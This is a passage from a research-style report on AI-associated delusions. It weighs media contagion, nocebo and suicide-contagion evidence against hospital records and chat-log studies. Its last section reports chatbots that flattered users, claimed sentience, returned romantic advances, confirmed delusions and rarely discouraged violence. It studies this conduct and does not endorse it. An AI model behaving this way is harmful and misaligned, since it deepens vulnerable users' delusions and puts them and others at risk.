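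The videos gave viewers an example to copy, while most press coverage of "TikTok tics" warned about them. In England, new tics among teenage girls peaked in March 2021 and then declined. By November, a Google search for the phenomenon found about 100 relevant results. Nothing here suggests that the warnings made matters worse, but the decline coincided with the end of lockdown, so it is not good evidence that they helped.

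### Anorexia in Hong Kong

Anorexia in Hong Kong is perhaps the most famous case of news coverage changing a psychiatric illness. In the early 1990s, the psychiatrist Sing Lee noticed that many anorexic patients there had no fear of being fat, which Western doctors considered essential to the disorder. In a 1993 study, Lee and colleagues found no such fear in 41 of 70 patients. Those 41 typically said they felt bloated, had stomach pain or were not hungry.

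In November 1994, a 14-year-old girl named Charlene Hsu Chi-Ying collapsed and died on a busy street in Hong Kong. Newspapers explained her death using the Western idea of anorexia, in which girls starve themselves because they want to be thin. In *Crazy Like Us* (2010), the journalist Ethan Watters argued that distressed young women learned a new way to be ill from the coverage. According to Watters, the Hong Kong psychiatrist Sing Lee had been seeing two or three anorexic patients a year, but by the end of the 1990s he was seeing that many a month, and by 2007 about 90% of his anorexic patients feared being fat.

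The change in what patients said is well supported. *The rise of eating disorders in Asia* describes a steady decline in cases without fear of fatness and a steady rise in the Western form and in bulimia. The size of the increase is less certain. Clinic records that Lee and colleagues published in 2010 show that their number of patients with eating disorders roughly doubled from 1987–1997 to 1998–2007, a much smaller rise than Watters' figures suggest.

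A steady change over many years does not suggest that a single death caused it. Advertising for slimming products, dieting and the number of specialists who could recognise anorexia were also increasing in Hong Kong. *The Evolution of Anorexia Nervosa in Singapore* (Lee and Wong, 2024) cites two Singapore studies that counted 126 anorexic patients in 1994–2002 and 271 in 2003–2010, a rise from about 14 a year to 34. A national treatment programme opened there in 2003, so some of the increase must be due to better detection, and the same could be true of Hong Kong.

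Another reason to doubt that patients swapped one explanation for another is that those without a fear of fatness had tended to weigh less before they became ill, and they binged and purged less often. They may have been a different group, which a growing number of weight-conscious patients came to outnumber.

The coverage could still have influenced what doctors asked patients and how patients explained their refusal to eat. Chatbot users might likewise start describing their experiences in phrases from the press, such as "the chatbot made me spiral".

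### Havana syndrome and the danger of deciding too early

Starting in 2016, US diplomats and intelligence officers in Havana, and later elsewhere, reported sudden headaches, dizziness and strange sounds. Some researchers proposed mass psychogenic illness, while others suspected a directed-energy attack.

US intelligence assessments in 2023 and January 2025 judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible for Havana syndrome, and suggested existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors instead. In June 2026 the outgoing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew both assessments, saying that they had left out evidence and relied on an ethically flawed medical study (Nava, 2026, *Outgoing DNI Tulsi Gabbard rescinds ‘ethically flawed’ Biden-era Havana Syndrome findings*). A government task force was still investigating in July (Biddle,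 2026, *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*).

On 8 December 2026, Republicans on a House committee issued a report accusing intelligence agencies of downplaying the cases for years. More than 1,400 federal officials have reported symptoms, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"*. Former officials told Raw Story, in *Havana syndrome victims say new report proves the CIA betrayed them* (2026), that the report confirmed their complaints of being abandoned. The cause remains in dispute ten years after the first reports, and neither the committee report nor the withdrawal of an earlier conclusion proves that anyone attacked the officials.

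A premature psychogenic diagnosis can make people stop looking for a physical cause, and patients who feel dismissed may not trust a later investigation. Similarly, if cases of AI-associated delusions rise along with news coverage, people may blame the coverage and overlook the chatbots' sycophancy, which is already a plausible cause. The companies that make the chatbots would have an interest in encouraging this explanation.

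### When one person's delusion passes to another

Delusions can pass between people, usually within a close relationship. In folie à deux, or shared psychosis, a person with a psychotic disorder convinces a second person, often a spouse or relative, that a delusion is true. Onyeogulu (2024), in *Can Psychosis Be Contagious?*, lists long emotional relationships, social isolation and stressful events among the risk factors. The second person often has a mental disorder too, so it may be unclear how much of their illness the first person caused.

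Folie à deux appears to be rare, but nobody knows how rare. Textbooks often put it at 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric admissions, but that figure comes from selected hospital patients and is a poor guide to the general population. A 2006 review by Danilo Arnone and colleagues found only 64 published cases from the previous dozen years or so. Families who share a delusion may not think they need a doctor, so many cases could go unrecorded. Doctors have traditionally separated the two people, which sometimes ends the second person's delusion but often isn't enough by itself.

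Onyeogulu mentions a concern that a chatbot could act as the inducer, and Dohnány and colleagues call the feedback loop they describe a "technological folie à deux." But in many accounts of AI-associated delusions, the user has the first odd idea and the chatbot goes along with it, which makes its role closer to the second person's. One useful difference from a convinced spouse is that a company can change how a chatbot responds.

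A newspaper reader has no such relationship with the people in the story, and usually hears that the belief was false. Folie à deux is therefore some reason to worry about chatbots, but very little reason to think that warnings about them could pass on a delusion.

### How AI-associated delusions compare

The table compares AI-associated delusions with the two outbreaks that have the best records.

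| | Tennessee school | Tic-like behaviours | AI-associated delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Headache, dizziness, nausea | Sudden movements and outbursts | Fixed false beliefs |
| Age and sex | Mostly students; 69% female | Median age 14 and 87% female in the largest registry | Teenagers and adults of both sexes in published cases |
| Do sufferers know one another? | Yes | Sometimes; others had only watched the same person | Usually no sign that they do |
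| Onset | Minutes to hours | Often days to weeks | Often during long use; over 300 hours of conversation in one case |
| Recovery | Usually fast | Often months or longer | No reliable estimate |
| When exposure stops | Most recovered quickly away from the school | Less time on social media made no clear difference | Known only from individual cases |

AI-associated delusions look least like the Tennessee outbreak. Delusions do not normally begin within minutes of seeing an ambulance or end when the person steps outside. The tic outbreak is a closer match because it lasted for months and linked strangers through a screen. Even so, viewers could copy a tic they saw without believing anything in particular, whereas copying a delusion requires becoming convinced of it.

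The cases also lack the usual sign of spread by example, a chain of people who saw or knew one another. Most conversations with a chatbot are private. If a news story about a delusional user had the same effect as Zimmermann's videos, new patients' delusions should resemble that user's in unusual details, and more cases should appear where many people saw the story.

Shared details will be harder to interpret than they were with tics. A video was the likely source when two strangers in Germany developed the same unusual tic. But two people who both believe they have awakened a conscious being inside ChatGPT may have read the same article, and they have also used the same product, whose replies may have flattered them in nearly the same words. A belief that appears in chat logs from before the article was published cannot have come from it. If a later patient repeats an error from the article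 that the chatbot never mentioned, that would be much better evidence of copying than a shared belief.

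## Population studies of news coverage, official warnings and awareness campaigns

If news stories about delusional chatbot users produce new cases, the extra cases should appear across a whole country in the weeks after a big story. Researchers have looked for similar rises in other problems, including side effects and suicide. They cannot keep the news from a comparison group, so many use a design called an interrupted time series. They count something regularly, such as prescriptions per month, and use the counts from before the coverage to predict what the later counts would have been without it. The difference between the predicted and actual counts is their estimate of the effect. The better studies also count something that the coverage should not have affected, in case another event in the same month produced the difference.

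### A thyroid pill that looked different

Eltroxin, a brand of thyroxine, replaces a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid lack. In 2007 its manufacturer moved production and changed the inactive ingredients. The new tablets that reached New Zealand differed in size and colour, but the active ingredient was the same, and independent tests found the two versions equivalent. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of adverse reactions in the 30 years before the change, and it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after it.

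In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the daily reports in the month before and the month after each of three television bulletins in 2008.

| Bulletin | Median reports per day, month before | Median reports per day, month after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 |

Only the first two of the three increases were statistically significant. Complaints rose most for symptoms the bulletins had named, and after the second bulletin only complaints about those symptoms rose significantly. The effect may have faded because viewers got used to the story, or because most people who were inclined to complain had already done so.

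Complaint rates were also higher in regions with more coverage. Auckland's media gave the story little coverage, and the region accounted for 16% of the reports with 31% of the population. Three regions where local newspapers covered it extensively accounted for 41% of the reports with 22% of the population, more than three times Auckland's rate per head. But one of the three had a pharmacist who campaigned against the new tablets, so the newspapers may partly have been responding to existing complaints.

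The main rival explanation is that the coverage led patients to report reactions they would normally have kept to themselves. Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* that most adverse reactions go unreported, and argue that the media improved drug monitoring. Some complaints probably had a physical basis. According to the New Zealand news site Scoop, the country's medicines regulator told doctors in June 2008 that some patients on the new tablets had raised levels of TSH, a hormone that rises when the thyroxine dose is too low.

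Events in Israel further support this explanation. When the same reformulation arrived there in 2011, patients began reporting signs of an underactive or overactive thyroid before their doctors knew the tablets had changed (Schwartzberg, Berkovitch and colleagues, 2017, *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*). The change also received heavy news coverage, and the health ministry had 800 reports by January 2012. In France, a different reformulation of thyroxine in 2017 led patients to report about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected in the country that year. Researchers there could find no pharmacological reason for them, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*.

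In New Zealand, then, some patients probably needed a different dose, while television coverage led many others to blame the tablets for symptoms they would have had anyway. Reports about chatbots could be a similar mixture, with some users harmed by the product and others blaming it for problems that have another cause.

### Reports of suicidal thoughts after television news

Headaches and itchy eyes are very different from psychosis, but a later scare in New Zealand involved psychiatric symptoms. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers ran stories about unhappy patients in February and April 2018, and the main television news ran four items between September and November.

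MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 in the newspaper period and 79 in the four months of television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which the television items had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

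This result is disturbing, but it has several possible explanations. Depression itself causes suicidal thoughts, so some patients may have had them all along and only now blamed the tablets. Others may have become more frightened and depressed after hearing that their medicine did not work. It is impossible to tell these groups apart from the database, which contains only people who complained. The evidence that viewers developed the particular symptoms they had heard about is also mixed, because reports of dizziness rose from 0.2 to 7 a month although no bulletin had mentioned it.

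MacKrill and colleagues conclude that television has a much stronger effect than print, perhaps because viewers identify with patients they can see. However, newspapers had covered the story first, so part of the later rise could reflect months of growing concern. By late September the complaints themselves were news, and one item reported that more than 200 people had made them. Coverage had helped to increase the number of complaints, which then became a reason for more coverage. A count of AI psychosis cases could grow in the same way.

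### Patients who stopped taking statins

Unlike side-effect reports, which record complaints, prescription records show what people do. In October 2013, critical coverage of statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent some heart attacks and strokes, began in Australia and Britain at almost the same time.

In Australia, about 1.5 million people watched each part of *Catalyst*, a two-part television programme that suggested doctors had overstated the benefits of statins. *The crux of the matter* (Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues, 2015) examined the dispensing records of 191,833 people. In the week of the first broadcast, 28.8% more people than expected stopped taking statins (95% confidence interval 15.4% to 43.7%). The excess then shrank by about 9% a week and disappeared after 18 weeks. Pharmacies were still dispensing 2.6% fewer statins when the study ended eight months later, which would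 correspond to about 60,900 people nationwide. The use of stomach-acid drugs, which similar patients take, did not change.

Stopping may have been reasonable for some viewers. Dispensing fell by 6.0% among people taking no other heart or diabetes medicines, who were probably at lower risk. But it also fell by 1.9% among people taking diabetes medicines, who had a great deal to lose by stopping. These falls occurred even though the programme carried a disclaimer telling viewers not to treat it as medical advice.

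In Britain, the media coverage of statins began with two articles in *The BMJ* and peaked in March 2014. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (Matthews, Herrett and colleagues, 2016) uses general practice records covering about 7% of the population. After the coverage, the odds that a patient would stop taking statins rose by 11% among those who had never had cardiovascular disease and by 12% among those who had. Over the whole study, patients in the first group failed to renew about 8% of prescriptions, so the increase meant roughly one extra patient stopping for every hundred prescriptions that ran out. The rate of stopping returned to normal after six months.

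A small change in the use of such a common treatment affects many people. Matthews and colleagues estimate that about 219,000 extra patients across the UK stopped taking statins, and project that this would lead to between 2,173 and 6,372 additional cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, over ten years. The projection assumes that the coverage caused the patients to stop. Two checks support that assumption. Prescriptions for glaucoma, another long-term preventive treatment, did not change, and the researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the coverage had happened a year earlier. Something else that affected only statins could still have contributed.

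The coverage does not seem to have discouraged eligible patients from starting statins, but doctors recorded fewer of the cardiovascular risk scores that identify many of those patients. Either doctors or patients may have been avoiding the conversation. Similarly, publicity about chatbots could lead psychiatric patients who expect disapproval to stop mentioning that they use one.

*Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction* (Nielsen and Nordestgaard, 2015) followed 674,900 people in Denmark who had started statins, and graded 1,931 news items as negative, neutral or positive. People exposed to more negative stories were more likely to stop within six months (odds ratio 1.09), and people exposed to more positive stories were less likely to (0.92). Those who stopped early went on to have 26% more heart attacks than similar patients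 who continued.

MacKrill and colleagues cite this as evidence that coverage "led to" heart attacks in Denmark, a stronger claim than the data support. People who stop a preventive drug may also smoke more or exercise less. In the Danish records, people who stopped statins tended to die more often in traffic accidents, which statins do not prevent, although that difference could be due to chance. Negative statin stories were also associated with early stopping of blood pressure drugs (odds ratio 1.15). Fear may have spread from one medicine to another, or the months with more negative stories may have differed in some other way.

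Many of the side effects that worried patients are not caused by statins. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (2026) pooled 19 blinded trials with 123,940 participants. Muscle problems and diabetes were already established risks, but of 66 other problems listed on statin labels, the trials supported only four, which did not include memory loss, depression or poor sleep. The labels had relied mainly on studies in which patients knew what they were taking and could therefore blame the drug for unrelated symptoms. A list of warning signs for AI-associated delusions would currently be based on case reports, chat logs and press stories, so it could easily include habits unrelated to becoming deluded.

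### Suicides after coverage of a celebrity's death

The strongest evidence that media coverage leads to imitation comes from research on suicide. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after the Goethe novel whose hero kills himself. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after media reports of suicide. Suicides rose by an average of 13% in the four weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, according to the University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020). When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. This second increase suggests imitation, because a general rise in despair would not obviously favour one method.

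*Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* lists three ways the reports might affect readers. They may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an accepted response to hardship, or think of a particular method.

The main weakness is how researchers choose their cases. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* notes that earlier studies had looked at single deaths or deaths the researchers picked themselves, often without explaining the choice. If researchers mostly study deaths that seemed to have an effect, the average effect they find will be too high. Four weeks is also too short to tell whether the reports caused additional deaths or brought forward some that would have happened later anyway.

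Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, fitted an epidemic model to US data around the death of Robin Williams in 2014 and the deaths of Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain, three days apart, in 2018. They found large but temporary increases in how readily suicidal thoughts and behaviour spread. The researchers assumed that suicide is contagious, so their results are better evidence about the size and duration of contagion than about whether it exists.

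These results help estimate g, the multiplier from the earlier model of publicity, which is the average number of further cases that each case produces. Suppose a country has 500 suicides every four weeks and one heavily publicised celebrity suicide a year. A 13% rise in the four weeks after that suicide would mean 65 more deaths. But the country has about 6,500 suicides a year, nearly all of them unknown to the public, so g would be only about 0.01. Coverage can therefore cause many deaths without accounting for most suicides.

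Other stories appear to protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. *Is the narrative the message?* found that suicides declined after reports with protective narratives, such as someone coping with a crisis, increased after reports with harmful ones, and hardly changed after reports with neither. It also describes a song by the rapper Logic whose title was the number of a US suicide helpline. Calls to the helpline rose sharply, and suicides fell in the periods when people discussed the song most on social media.

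Whole-population comparisons like these cannot show that the people who were saved had heard the song or read the story. Experiments with individuals provide some of the missing evidence. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a recent meta-analysis in which stories of hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts, most clearly among vulnerable people. Personal stories also did better than other prevention messages. There is much less evidence on whether guidelines for journalists save lives, since only three of the 15 studies in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, a 2026 meta-analysis, measured suicides.

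A story can influence whether and how someone carries out a suicide, but nobody decides to become deluded, so a 13% rise in suicides gives little reason to expect a similar rise in delusions after a report about delusion. Coverage may have more influence on what people do once they are deluded. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 hypothesis paper on mothers with psychosis who kill their children, proposes that media exposure can affect the form such violence takes. Its evidence comes largely from studies of suicide and mass killings, so the idea remains untested. For now, the best-supported danger in coverage of AI psychosis is that some stories also report suicides.

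### The boxed warning on antidepressants

An official warning has advantages over a television programme because specialists review the evidence, choose the words and address them to prescribers. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered a warning about antidepressant use by people under 18, printed in a black box on the label, the agency's most prominent kind. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* reports that randomised trials had found suicidal thinking and behaviour about twice as often in young people on antidepressants as in those on placebo, although no one in the trials died by suicide. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

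Doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants after the warning. *Duty to Warn*, a defence of the warning, cites a study by Libby and colleagues in which prescriptions for depressed young people were 10% below the expected level by June 2007. In the Netherlands and the UK, antidepressant use also dipped during intense media coverage, especially among the young. But *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that the dips were temporary, and total use of the main class of antidepressants doubled between 2000 and 2010. The effect on prescribing also extended to people outside the target group, according to *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents*.

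Critics believe the warnings caused deaths by keeping depressed young people from treatment. Their best-known evidence is a 2014 study in *The BMJ* by Christine Lu, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues, which used the records of 11 US health plans covering millions of people. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was about 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. In 2024 Soumerai, Lu and others reviewed the wider literature in *Health Affairs* and again concluded that the warnings had done more harm than good.

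The study's weak point is its measure of suicide attempts. Insurance records often don't show whether an injury was deliberate, so Lu and colleagues counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs instead. That count includes some accidents and misses every attempt by another method. The absolute increases were also small, about two extra poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults, and deaths by suicide did not change in any age group.

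A comparison of whole populations, which many researchers call an ecological study, also cannot show that the young people who poisoned themselves were the ones who had gone without antidepressants. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020) argue in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* that opponents of the warning cited several ecological studies misleadingly.

Less medication does not always mean less care, either. *Duty to Warn* cites Valluri and colleagues, who found that young people with newly diagnosed depression became more likely to receive psychotherapy after the FDA's warning. It also cites Kafali and colleagues, who found that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. On this view, the warning made doctors more careful, as the FDA intended. But a national average could hide a worse result for young people in places without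 enough therapists.

The fall in prescribing is well established, while the claim that it increased suicidal behaviour is plausible but unproven. Even so, the episode should worry anyone drafting a warning about chatbots. The FDA based its warning on randomised trials, which are far better evidence than anyone has about AI-associated delusions, yet 20 years later researchers still disagree about whether the warning helped.

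### A psychosis campaign in Norway

The strongest evidence that a public message can help people with psychosis comes from the area around Stavanger in Norway. People often have psychotic symptoms for months or years before getting treatment, a delay researchers call the duration of untreated psychosis. The Early Treatment and Intervention in Psychosis programme (TIPS) set out in 1996 to shorten this delay and find out whether earlier treatment improved patients' lives.

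TIPS combined a clinic with a campaign that advertised in newspapers, on the radio and in cinemas, and taught teachers, social workers and family doctors to recognise early psychosis. *Exploring key determinants of health among individuals with serious mental Illness* describes a specialist detection team that patients, relatives and friends could telephone directly. People with psychosis then entered a two-year programme of medication, psychotherapy and family education. The researchers compared patients in the campaign area, which had about 370,000 inhabitants, with patients in two other Scandinavian areas that offered the same kind of treatment without the early-detection campaign.

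Patients in the campaign area had gone a median of five weeks without treatment, compared with 16 weeks elsewhere. *Early intervention in schizophrenia* describes this as a reduction from 16 weeks to 5, and says the advantage disappeared when the information campaign stopped. A later paper by Inge Joa and colleagues put the median at about 15 weeks once the advertising had ended. The detection team had stayed open throughout, but few people called when its number was no longer advertised, so an easily accessible clinic was not enough by itself.

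*Early intervention in schizophrenia* also quotes much larger figures for the same programme, a fall from 114 weeks to 20. The difference is probably because those figures are means, which a few people who go untreated for many years can raise a great deal.

TIPS was not a randomised trial, and the comparison areas may have differed in other ways. A campaign can also shorten the median delay without getting anyone treated sooner, if it brings in people with very recent symptoms who would otherwise never have come. For example, if five patients went untreated for 4, 10, 16, 30 and 60 weeks, the median is 16. If a campaign adds four people with delays of 1, 2, 3 and 5 weeks, who would have recovered without seeing a doctor, the median falls to 5, although the original five waited as long as before.

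That example is deliberately extreme. People whose psychosis lasts long enough to be diagnosed often get treatment eventually, so many of the early arrivals in Stavanger would probably have come later anyway. Delays became long again after the campaign, which makes a lasting difference between the areas an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a change in who came. The number of new patients in each period would help show whether the same people came earlier or different people came.

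Other attempts to shorten the delay have had mixed results, according to *Early intervention in schizophrenia*. The potential gain is probably larger in the United States, where patients often reach specialist services a year or more after their psychosis begins. *Reducing the duration of untreated psychosis and its impact in the U.S* set out a plan to adapt TIPS for southern Connecticut, with a clinic in the Boston area for comparison.

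### What set the Norwegian campaign apart

TIPS differed from the health scares in many ways, and nobody can say for certain which difference mattered. The most obvious difference is what frightened people could do next. In Stavanger they could ring a specialist who would find out whether something was wrong. Viewers of *Catalyst* could stop a useful medicine on their own, and Eltroxin patients could do little but complain, because New Zealand paid for no other brand. After the government announced alternatives in October 2008, monthly reports fell from 492 in September to 21 in November. Media interest was also fading, but having a choice may have calmed some patients.

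*Primary prevention of psychosis through interventions in the symptomatic prodromal phase* argues that the campaign and the detection team were both likely to be critical to TIPS. The team would also have dealt with false alarms. Its experts could tell a teenager with ordinary exam nerves that this was not psychosis, whereas someone who reads an alarming article has to work it out alone or ask a chatbot.

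TIPS also gave relatives and friends a way to act. Someone who has lost insight will not respond to an advertisement about psychosis, but their mother might. The drug warnings, by contrast, relied mostly on patients and prescribers to act.

A warning's accuracy does not determine whether its results are good. The FDA's warning was based on randomised trials and the statin stories were often based on much weaker evidence, but treatment fell after both. An accurate warning can still do harm if people respond by giving up something that protects them more than it endangers them.

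Giving up a chatbot is usually safer than giving up a statin. Most users would lose some convenience and might sleep more. Stopping may be harder for someone who depends on a chatbot, and the Florida man described earlier was grieving for a lost chatbot when he died. A warning telling everyone to stop at once could therefore be poor advice for the few who are already ill, unless someone is ready to help them afterwards.

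The effects of publicity can also be short-lived. The rise in people stopping statins after a burst of bad publicity disappeared within about six months, and the benefits of TIPS disappeared when its advertising ended. Press coverage of AI psychosis comes in bursts, usually after a death or a lawsuit, so a family may need the information two years after the last big story.

The results in Stavanger cannot prove that a campaign about chatbots would work as well. The data on treatment delays do not show whether the advertisements made healthy people anxious, which the Toronto ADHD workshop suggests is worth checking. The Stavanger campaign taught people to recognise psychosis whatever its cause, whereas a warning about AI psychosis attributes it to chatbots. Parents who have learned to recognise psychosis are more likely to ring the clinic that day than parents who blame the chatbot, who may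 take away their son's phone and wait for him to recover.

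## Clinical records and chat logs: what is known about actual cases

Whether those parents would be right to blame the chatbot depends on what chatbots do in actual cases. Most early accounts came from newspapers. Researchers in Tennessee and Denmark have since searched hospital records for mentions of chatbots, and a few users have donated conversations in which a delusion developed.

### The Vanderbilt records

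Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the largest of these searches in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. It covers 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's public launch, and 15 April 2026. Lee's Korean explainer *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026) reports that the researchers searched 578,058 records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They kept only records that related to AI and whose main diagnosis included psychosis, which left 73 patients. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes how three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into the groups below.

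| Group | Patients | In their first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Psychosis, with chatbot use that seemed neutral | 17 | 18% |

The first group makes up 0.013% of the 215,712 patients, or about one in 7,700. This is not a chatbot user's risk of psychosis, because most of the patients had other problems and some had probably never used a chatbot. Lee points out that chatbot use doesn't appear in the notes if nobody asks about it, so the true number of cases may also be higher.

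In 18 of the 28 cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. They judged it to be the object of the delusion in six cases and a catalyst in only three. This agrees with Torous's view that true catalyst cases are rare. But nobody has clinically validated the rating system. Early psychosis is also easy to miss, so a patient with no earlier symptoms in their notes may still have had some.

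Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks the share of first episodes is large because people whose psychosis is just beginning are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. She told Psychiatric News that this makes them especially vulnerable to a chatbot. But people in a first episode are also often young, so they may use chatbots more. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from a patient they have never met, so they may be more likely to record chatbot use in these cases. The numbers are small, with 17 first episodes in the first group and 8 in the second.

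One psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven such patients in a year, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health. A hospital that searches its records because its staff have noticed such patients may have more cases than most, or more attentive staff. In Boston, Torous expected a surge of patients after reading the news coverage, but the Harvard Gazette reports that it never came. If publicity could quickly make large numbers of people ill, Torous should have seen some of them.

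### Delusions about AI without a chatbot

The 28 patients in the second group are the clearest evidence that culture can supply the theme of a delusion without chatbot use. They had delusions about AI, but nothing in their notes suggested that they had used it. Some may have used it without telling anyone, but unless nearly all of them did, people can pick up the theme from films, advertisements, conversation or the news.

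Delusions have featured new machines for more than two centuries. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history in 1810, when John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed that people were controlling him with an "air loom", a machine that used magnetically charged gases. In 1919 Victor Tausk described patients who attributed their thoughts and movements to "influencing machines" built from the most advanced technology of the day.

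Old hospital records show the same thing on a larger scale. In Slovenian records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. In American records, technological themes increased over the twentieth century. Burns and colleagues studied 228 adults with psychosis in an American outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 had delusions about technology, and the odds of such delusions rose by about 15% a year (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%), a rate that would roughly triple them in eight years. The increase began before newspapers wrote about AI psychosis, so a further rise in AI themes would not by itself show that the coverage had caused it.

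Several researchers have described patients with delusions about the internet who had no experience of it. A 2005 paper reported that such delusions appeared only once the internet had become prominent in the culture. Both observations suggest that people can develop delusions about a technology just from hearing about it.

A single film can also shape a delusion. In 2012 Joel and Ian Gold described five patients who believed that their lives were being continuously filmed and broadcast, and who referred explicitly to *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man in that position. This is probably the best precedent for a news story about AI psychosis supplying the details of someone's delusion. However, five cases cannot show that the film made anybody ill. The Golds regarded the delusion as a culturally shaped version of familiar ones, such as being watched or being extraordinarily important.

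Stompe and colleagues asked in the title of a 2003 paper whether the contents of schizophrenic delusions were "old wine in new bottles". The phrase expresses the view that the basic forms of delusion, such as persecution and grandiosity, stay much the same while each period supplies new details. Caldwell and Ho similarly note in *Machine madness* (2025), a case report from Dartmouth, that delusions often reflect the wider concerns of society. If that view is right, a warning about chatbots might change only the details of people's delusions.

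The Slovenian records fit this view less neatly, because one kind of delusion became more frequent as well as taking on new details. Hirjak and Fuchs proposed that modern technology is especially well suited to psychosis because its workings are hidden, it acts at a distance and it easily produces illusions. Bokhari and colleagues also concede that the theory risks being circular, since any new machine that appears in a delusion can count as confirmation. They suggest that researchers predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies.

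A more basic difference between chatbots and the earlier machines is that a chatbot replies when a user asks whether a delusion is true, and sometimes its answer confirms the delusion. The air loom was imaginary, and a television doesn't answer when a viewer asks whether the newsreader is sending them messages.

### What users and chatbots wrote to each other

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that conversations with chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, such as whether the user endorsed a delusion. People checked a sample of 560 labels, and the model's labels matched the majority human judgment 78% of the time.

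More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 18 of the 19 logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it back within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. When users wrote about wanting to hurt someone, the chatbot discouraged violence in only about one in six cases.

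Publicity helped to determine who donated these logs. The researchers recruited between September 2025 and January 2026, when the label "AI psychosis" was already common, and some of the users had already told their stories to journalists. A person who had never read about it might not have thought to volunteer. But later publicity could not change what the chatbots had already written. A purely social explanation has to account for these replies, and the label cannot explain any written before it existed.

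The logs alone do not show that the replies changed what users believed, since the chatbots might only have echoed users' beliefs. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion* with 390,447 messages from 19 people, apparently from much the same collection of logs. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages, and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

In their statistical model, each delusional message pushes later messages towards delusion, and the push fades with every turn. For a user's message, the model can be written as

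log-odds of delusion = α + β₁ × C + β₂ × U

where C is what remains of the push from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and U is what remains of the push from the user's own. The two β values measure how strongly each affects the user, and α is the user's starting tendency. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

The researchers then removed C from the model. If chatbots only echoed their users, removing it should have made little difference, but the model without C fitted the data significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The table shows the estimated influence along each path. A half-life is the number of turns before half of a message's influence fades.

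| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average size in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages on later ones | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages on later ones | 2.52 | 1.09 |

An influence of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and an influence of 1.09 by about 3. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded quickly. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues compare to a flywheel, did the most to keep a delusion going.

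In the model, delusional replies help predict what users write next, but this does not show that the replies cause it. Suppose a user who has missed another night's sleep starts to write more strangely. The chatbot might pick up on hints too faint to count as delusional and reply with a delusion just before the user states one openly. The reply would then predict the user's next message even if lack of sleep caused both. The very large test statistic also partly reflects the number of messages. All of those messages came from 19 people who had become deluded, so the data cannot show how the same replies affect other users.

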